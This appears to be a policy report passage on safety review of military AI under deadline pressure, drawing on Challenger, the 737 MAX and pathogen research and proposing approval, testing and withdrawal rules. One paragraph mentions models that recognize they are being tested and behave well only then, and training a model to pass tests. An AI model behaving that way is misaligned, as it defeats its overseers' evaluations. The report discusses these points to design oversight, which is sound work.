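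The coldest launch before the Challenger disaster was a classified military mission in January 1985. Hot gas blew past some of its booster seals, which were at about 53°F (12°C). On January 27, 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F. NASA's managers objected that a warm flight had damaged seals too, so the engineers had not shown that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. The engineers later testified that they had been asked to prove the shuttle unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. A seal failed the next morning, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

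The engineers had better evidence than either side noticed. They and the managers mainly discussed the flights with damaged seals, among which temperature did not seem to matter. The commission also counted the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been less than 1 in 200. This comparison needs no new test and takes a few minutes, so a one-day delay could have given someone time to make it.

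According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent history of seal problems, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. The Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch that day if they had known all the facts. It also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference and that none was on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. NASA had safety staff, but they did not know about the decision and so could not object to it.

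### Columbia and a second deadline

NASA did not fly again for more than two and a half years, but it later set another tight schedule. Completing the flights due by February 2004 would have given the shuttle programme about the same workload as in 1986. CAIB concluded that this goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the foam strike of October 2002, one of the events that led NASA to treat foam loss as normal. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, so an inquiry that interviewed only managers would have found no schedule pressure.

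A faster safety review might have saved Columbia's crew. The board examined a rescue by a second shuttle, Atlantis, which technicians were already preparing. If managers had discovered the damage in the first week, Atlantis could perhaps have launched by February 10, about five days before the air on Columbia would have become unbreathable. The rescue would have been risky, and it would have depended on pictures of the wing that managers did not pursue.

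### Stopping pathogen research

The US government stopped one kind of research on dangerous pathogens so that safety review could catch up. In this research, virologists alter viruses to learn which mutations would let them spread between mammals. The results can help identify threats in nature and guide vaccine work, but an altered virus that escaped could start a pandemic.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

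The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review framework. Agencies such as NIH had to refer a proposal to a review group in the department if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The group had reviewed three projects by January 2023, according to a GAO report that month. That may be because such work is rare, or because NIH referred too little of it. GAO could not assume the work was rare, because the department had not given agencies a clear standard for "reasonably anticipated".

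In one disputed case, NIH decided that a bat coronavirus project run by the EcoHealth Alliance, which worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, did not need the extra review because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have caused COVID-19. But the case shows a weakness in the rule, because officials had to decide whether to review an experiment by predicting a result that scientists could learn only by running it.

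Virologists had the opposite complaint, that the review was slow and held up useful work. The 2014 pause halted MERS studies in mice, which researchers needed to test treatments, until NIH granted exemptions. Two influenza laboratories waited about four years for permission to resume. The review group also worked in private, so neither side could check its reasoning. Both complaints can be justified, because the referral rule determines how many dangerous projects reviewers see, while the number of reviewers and their procedures determine how long each project waits. Adding reviewers would shorten the wait but would not bring unreferred projects to review.

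A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was complete. The order also ended American funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. That July, NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The 120 days ran out in September 2025 without a published replacement, so researchers had a temporary ban but not the rules that were supposed to end it, much as developers of autonomous weapons had waited for the new Directive 3000.09.

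This kind of pause is practical when a government funds the work and can count the projects. But it is a blunt way to deal with slow review, because it delays harmless experiments as long as dangerous ones.

### The 737 MAX and delegated review

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its review of new aircraft to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing's engineers know its designs better than the government can, and the FAA has never had enough staff to check every part itself. For decades this arrangement coincided with a very good safety record, but the company that wants the approval pays the delegated reviewers.

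Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Several FAA staff responsible for the aircraft did not know of the change. The software also relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

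In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents from its delegated-review organization said they faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. A House of Representatives committee later published the results. Boeing had evidence of this pressure before the aircraft entered service, though the survey doesn't show that it caused the mistakes in MCAS.

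Boeing and the FAA also deferred repairs. In 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to correct this in 2020 and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. The FAA then estimated that without a repair to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA may have thought it had time, because 15 crashes over several decades is less than one every two years, and only a small part of the eventual fleet was flying.

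### Updates and secrecy in military AI

Of these cases, the 737 MAX is probably the closest to military AI, because an AI developer knows its model much better than the buyer does, and reviewers may approve one version while users receive another. Boeing's change to MCAS was a single decision that someone could have reported on one page. The effects of retraining a model are much harder to report, so the buyer would also have to repeat its tests.

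Frequent updates make the drug findings harder to apply to AI. A drug stays the same after approval, so evidence about it accumulates for years. Doernberg and colleagues studied drugs approved after a 2008 change in safety rules and found that, among those that needed a safety action within five years, the median time to the first action was 1.8 years. If the Pentagon replaced a model every few months, a problem that slow to appear would usually surface after the model had been replaced, and nobody would know whether its successor had the same fault. But testers can quickly repeat their trials on a new model, while a drug company can't repeat a clinical trial for every batch. AI reviewers therefore have less reason to rely on slow evidence from users, provided they have tests that resemble the conditions of use.

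Challenger's lesson about the burden of proof applies to software with little change, and in one respect more strongly, because suspected faults are often quicker to test. Thiokol's engineers could not run a full booster test on a cold night at a few hours' notice. An Army tester who suspects that a vision model fails in rain can often check the same day, so a manager who demands proof should also give her time to look for it.

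The pathogen pause is a poor model for most military AI. The White House could stop 21 projects and consider them one by one, but the Pentagon has hundreds of AI uses, many of them harmless. The problem of referral is more relevant, because a rule that requires review only for models someone expects to be used in a weapon will miss an AI office assistant that is later used to rank targets.

Secrecy limits all of these comparisons. Carpenter and his critics could argue about particular drugs because the FDA publishes its approval dates, and the Rogers Commission took most of its testimony in public. Military approvals are often classified, and so are many failures. Researchers would need about 140 approvals near the deadline and 140 at other times to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Carpenter's corrected figures, 15% against 5%. Successive versions of one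 model would count for less, because they may share the same faults. The effect of deadlines on the timing of approvals would be much easier to test. The counter-drone task force could publish how many approvals came on each day of the 30-day limit without naming any weapons, and a cluster on days 29 and 30 would be a reason to check those approvals first.

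## Which rules keep review ahead of release?

Officials can meet almost any deadline by asking for less evidence, unless another rule stops them. Armed forces and AI companies have several such rules. Most take time to follow, and a programme office in a hurry can often avoid them.

### Approval from outside the programme

The simplest rule requires a signature from someone who does not answer to the head of the programme. The senior review of autonomous weapons in the United States works this way, as do the higher approval levels in Britain's JSP 936. An outside official loses little if the programme misses its deadline, which makes her a fairer judge of the risk but can make her too cautious. She may need only a few days to read a file, but it can wait for months if she has many others. The rule fails if the programme's managers decide whether they need her signature, or if a superior who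 wants the system released can replace her.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, contains a weaker version. A person must review and approve any change an AI tool writes to a function that is critical to safety or security. That person may belong to the development team, and the instruction favours delegating decisions "to the lowest practical level". The rule could also fail if AI tools produce more changes than people can review carefully. A reviewer with 600 changes to check in a 40-hour week would have four minutes for each.

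This approval applies to code that AI writes, not to how an AI model behaves. If a coding assistant rewrites the abort function of the Army's armed drone, a person must approve the change. If a contractor retrains the drone's vision model, the clause probably doesn't apply, although retraining could change the drone's behaviour much more.

Another paragraph of the instruction covers part of that gap. For each AI-enabled capability, Pentagon organizations must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring the results during use. The instruction is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers software at any price, inside or outside an acquisition programme. It should therefore apply to the office assistant that a targeting cell starts using to rank targets. But the organization that wants the software also sets the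 benchmarks, and it can request an exception through an online portal. The instruction itself sets no criteria or end date for exceptions.

The instruction also describes tests as "continuous activities, not final gates". Continuous testing finds faults early, but without a gate, a team never has to stop and decide whether those faults are too serious for release. The benchmark check before deployment is such a gate, so a programme office that reads only the advice on continuous testing will misunderstand the policy.

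### Requirements in statute

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so a review required by law is harder to remove. But Congress is slow to pass laws and to correct them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to use this tool in its June 2026 draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn Directive 3000.09's review process into law and add criteria for testing. Operators would need a way to intervene or stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. DOT&E would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision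 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow military AI in general. The Republican majority accepted text that came mostly from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

None of this was law by mid-November. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill in a 50–46 vote in July and has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version that month, and committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact a compromise by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the AI provisions could return in next year's bill even if this one expires.

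The House bill would also create an AI incident reporting programme, which improves the chances that some version of the Senate's repository survives. But the House committee's version included a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up the security authorization and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A compromise could therefore require a review by law while also creating legal pressure to finish it quickly.

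Even a strong law can fail without funding. The Senate draft gives DOT&E more to do, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can pressure officials who ignore its instructions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A similar penalty for a late test report would cost the Pentagon very little and might work better than another letter.

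### Clocks and reused tests

A time limit on reviewers does the least harm if it starts only when the evidence is complete. Someone then has to decide what counts as complete, which is the weak point of the counter-drone memo's 10-day limit. The programme office and the reviewer could avoid most arguments about this if they agreed on a list of evidence when the project starts and the reviewer had a few days to point out anything missing.

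When a review misses its deadline, sending the case to a more senior official, as happens under the counter-drone memo, is safer than counting silence as approval. The drug record suggests that reviewers hurry near a deadline, and they would have even more reason to do so if approval were automatic.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes different time limits on review for different uses. Chatbots and document summaries would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools such as analysis aids would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Targeting software and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but one model could fall into all three groups as its use changes, and would need a new review each time it moved to a stricter group.

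Courtney would also have his proposed joint certification board lose its authority to the individual services if it missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. This is better than automatic approval because someone would still have to sign off on a system.

Reusing earlier tests can save more time than setting a deadline. Courtney, a US Navy officer, reports that security authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army may also need a separate assessment to move a model from its office network to devices in the field. The Pentagon's software instruction should help because it requires authorizing officials to accept standard security evidence from other parts of the department. That evidence must list the remaining weaknesses as well as the protections.

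The instruction does not create the same duty for evidence of performance. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. Navy testers don't have to accept the Air Force's results, or even read them. They shouldn't accept the results without checking them, because salt air and different turbines could change the error rate. They could reuse the test methods and security checks, then focus on what is different about ships.

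Reusing an old approval becomes unsafe when a team under release pressure calls a large change small to avoid a new review. A fixed set of tests, run on every new version, would catch many of these cases. The testers must keep their data away from the contractor, who could otherwise train the model to pass. Courtney quotes a Pentagon manual that already requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

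### Interim approvals and signed risks

An interim approval adds almost no delay if the programme can describe a use that avoids the known fault, such as sorting video in dry weather. To prevent indefinite deferral, the approval needs an end date and a stated test that would justify extending it. Pressure usually comes at renewal, when users already depend on the system and the test has still not been done.

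A written risk acceptance should state the fault, who could be harmed, how users can avoid it and when the repair is due. If the official who signed it leaves, the successor should have to sign it again. Otherwise the risk can remain after everyone who understood it has left, as seems to have happened with the Osprey.

Reporting to the legislature makes it harder for officials to sign off carelessly. Congress already requires notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09, but a programme can accept a serious risk without asking for a waiver. A broader rule would require notice of every serious unresolved fault in a fielded AI system. Officials could still use vague language, reporting that a model "may have reduced accuracy in some conditions" without disclosing a specific fault, such as errors with buses in the rain.

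### Safety cases

A safety case requires the team to explain why its evidence is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the Army's vision model, the main claim might be that analysts can safely use it to sort drone video in dry weather. The team would support this with smaller claims and attach test results to each. Two of these might be that the model recognizes vehicles in the local terrain and that analysts catch most of its mistakes.

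This helps a reviewer find the weakest step and can also show that a reasonable-looking argument is fragile. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

The Pentagon's testers use the term "assurance case" for much the same thing. Courtney found that each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough, including sample sizes and which attacks testers must simulate. A law passed in 2025 calls for a common framework for assessing AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027.

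OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.) Ideally, these documents would be as rigorous as safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". Its initial guidelines include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and an alarm that automatically pauses a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would also measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and block it if that rate exceeds a set level. This is a good idea because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all.

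The September guidelines don't cover deployment, so they don't apply to military use. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another it must pass before release to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, but the company didn't promise in the post that it always will.

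Safety cases are least reliable when their authors want the product released, because they can choose favourable evidence and leave out an awkward assumption without writing anything false. One remedy is to pay a second team to write the best case against release, which could take a few weeks for a weapon. An office that can't spare the people could at least ask the authors which result would have changed their minds.

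### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see a problem as it develops, whereas an outside auditor usually arrives after the work is finished. Embedding therefore need not delay a release much. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. But evaluators who depend on the company for access have a reason to soften their criticism, and a company under pressure can listen to them and release the model anyway. To hold back a release, evaluators would need the right to publish their objections or a rule that requires the company to answer them before release.

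President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and described it as a way for companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little more than embarrassment. Illinois's audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028, has a stronger legal basis, but a state generally can't regulate how the federal government uses a product it has bought.

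Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. They did not specify who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

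The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. Perplexity may still help track general progress, but it would not show whether a model can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

### Noticing a fault and withdrawing the system

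Monitoring is the main protection against faults that no test found. It works only if users can stop the system once they notice a fault, and a fast way to stop it helps little if nobody realizes for weeks that they should. OpenAI has built a mechanism that stops the output of its models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

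Suppose analysts check 50 of a vision model's identifications a day, and its error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. On average they will find two errors a day instead of one, which is easy to miss. An alarm set to sound at 16 errors in ten days would catch the change about 84% of the time, and would give a false alarm in about 5% of ten-day periods at the normal error rate. If they checked 500 identifications a day, an alarm could do equally well after one day. How quickly a model is withdrawn therefore depends mostly on how many outputs people check.

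The armed forces must be the ones to withdraw an AI system from military use. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11's ban on unapproved changes to fielded systems also stops a company from disabling one. A company that discovers a dangerous fault can therefore only warn the military and wait for it to act.

A unit should practise going back to its previous model or working by hand, because a commander who learns of a fault and has no fallback may decide that a bad tool is better than none. A drill might take a day, and keeping the old model ready takes some computing power. Courtney notes that the monthly reports required by Hegseth's January memo focus on new capabilities, not on fielded ones whose performance is getting worse. He would add automatic monitoring and quarterly reviews of the Pentagon's fastest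 AI projects.

### Which rules reach military use?

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Does it reach military use? |
|---|---|---|
| AI provisions in the Senate defence bill | Not law | Yes, if Congress passes them |
| Pentagon software instruction | In force | Yes, but not research and early prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | A company proposal, partly in practice | No, except by improving the model the military buys |
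| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Not directly, since they work at the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not directly, since it binds no military office |
| Illinois audits | Begin in 2028 | Not directly |

The Pentagon could extend the company rules to military use through its contracts. Before accepting a model, it could require the developer's safety case and audit findings, and ask how far they apply to the planned use. This would fit the faster purchasing rules as long as vendors prepared the documents before public release.

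### An invented example: 30 days for a new model

In an invented example, a headquarters uses a model to identify vehicles in drone images, and its targeting cell relies on the results. The developer releases version 2, and the headquarters must have it ready in 30 days. Version 1 stays in use in the meantime. The model runs on a platform that already has its authorization to operate. Without that authorization, the headquarters probably could not meet the deadline.

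| Days | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Security scan; the developer lists what has changed | The platform's authorization and the tests of the screen layout still apply. Staff may use version 2 to summarize office documents |
| 4–5 | Both versions identify vehicles in 8,000 stored images | Version 2 is wrong on 4% and version 1 on 6%. On the 400 rain images, version 2 makes 32 errors and version 1 makes 20 |
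| 6–15 | Both versions identify vehicles in 1,000 new rain images; 12 analysts try version 2 with some deliberate errors planted | Version 2 makes 80 errors in rain and version 1 makes 50. Analysts catch three-quarters of the planted errors |
| 16–22 | A team acting as the enemy tries to fool the model | Two kinds of decoy fool both versions |
| 23–25 | Staff practise switching back to version 1 | The first attempt takes 50 minutes and the second takes 6 |
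| 26–30 | The programme writes a safety case; an outside official decides | Approval for restricted use |

On day 5, a manager in a hurry could have released version 2 for everything, because it made a third fewer errors overall. Its worse result in rain could still have been luck. The two versions differed on 28 of the stored rain images: version 2 alone was wrong on 20, and version 1 alone was wrong on 8. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. But the testers had also checked nine other conditions, such as dust and darkness, and the chance of getting at least one split that uneven by luck in ten comparisons is about one in three. Testing on the new images settled the question in ten days.

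If analysts miss a quarter of the model's errors, about 2% of version 2's identifications in rain would be wrong and go unnoticed, compared with 1.25% of version 1's. In dry weather, the figures would be about 1% for version 2 and 1.5% for version 1. Version 2 is therefore safer in dry weather but more dangerous in rain. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case all four figures are too low.

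The official therefore approves version 2 for dry weather on the headquarters network, with an analyst checking each identification. Version 1 handles rain. The official excludes field laptops because nobody has assessed the model on them. The approval expires after 90 days, and the developer expects to fix the problem in six weeks, which leaves time to test the repair.

By day 30, the team has found two decoys that work, but it doesn't know how many it missed. Analysts who were alert during a short trial may check less carefully after three months, so the headquarters should plant errors again before it renews the approval. The Department of Defense (2025) lists "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, among the things developmental testers should examine.

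The schedule also depends on having enough staff. If each analyst spends five days on the trial, it takes a total of 60 working days from people who have other jobs. A headquarters with too few testers could meet the deadline only by dropping the new rain images or the trial, and then it would have no good basis for the restriction.

### Do stricter rules drive work into exempt channels?

Teams tend to avoid slow reviews when they legally can. If a new rule requires another signature for autonomous weapons, a programme office has a stronger reason to call its weapon semi-autonomous or keep it in the experimental phase. Reviewers could then know less about the riskiest projects than they did before the rule. This objection is serious because the services use the middle tier, where DOT&E oversees only a small share of projects.

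The best response is to base the review requirement on what the system does. The software instruction exempts research and early prototypes, but the exemption ends if the software enters operational use. Other review rules could work the same way, with a limit on how many units may try an experimental system before it counts as operational. A quick check for harmless tools would also give teams less reason to avoid review. Some would still avoid it, so extra signatures make more sense for weapons and targeting tools than for office software.

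### Do interim approvals become permanent?

Temporary approvals could often be renewed repeatedly without further testing. Once people depend on a system, an official who lets its approval lapse will get complaints, but one who renews it probably won't hear about it again. If officials renew nine times out of ten, a 90-day approval has about a two-thirds chance of being renewed four times in a row.

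An approval therefore needs more than an end date. The first renewal could require the missing test result, and the second could require a more senior signature and a report to Congress. The old version should also stay available, because an official can let an approval lapse much more easily if users can go back to something that works.

This reply is weaker for a system that has no older version, such as the first working defence at a base under attack. Switching it off on day 90 because a report is late could kill people. For such a system, a senior official should have to decide in writing at the end date whether to keep it running, and the missing tests should take priority.
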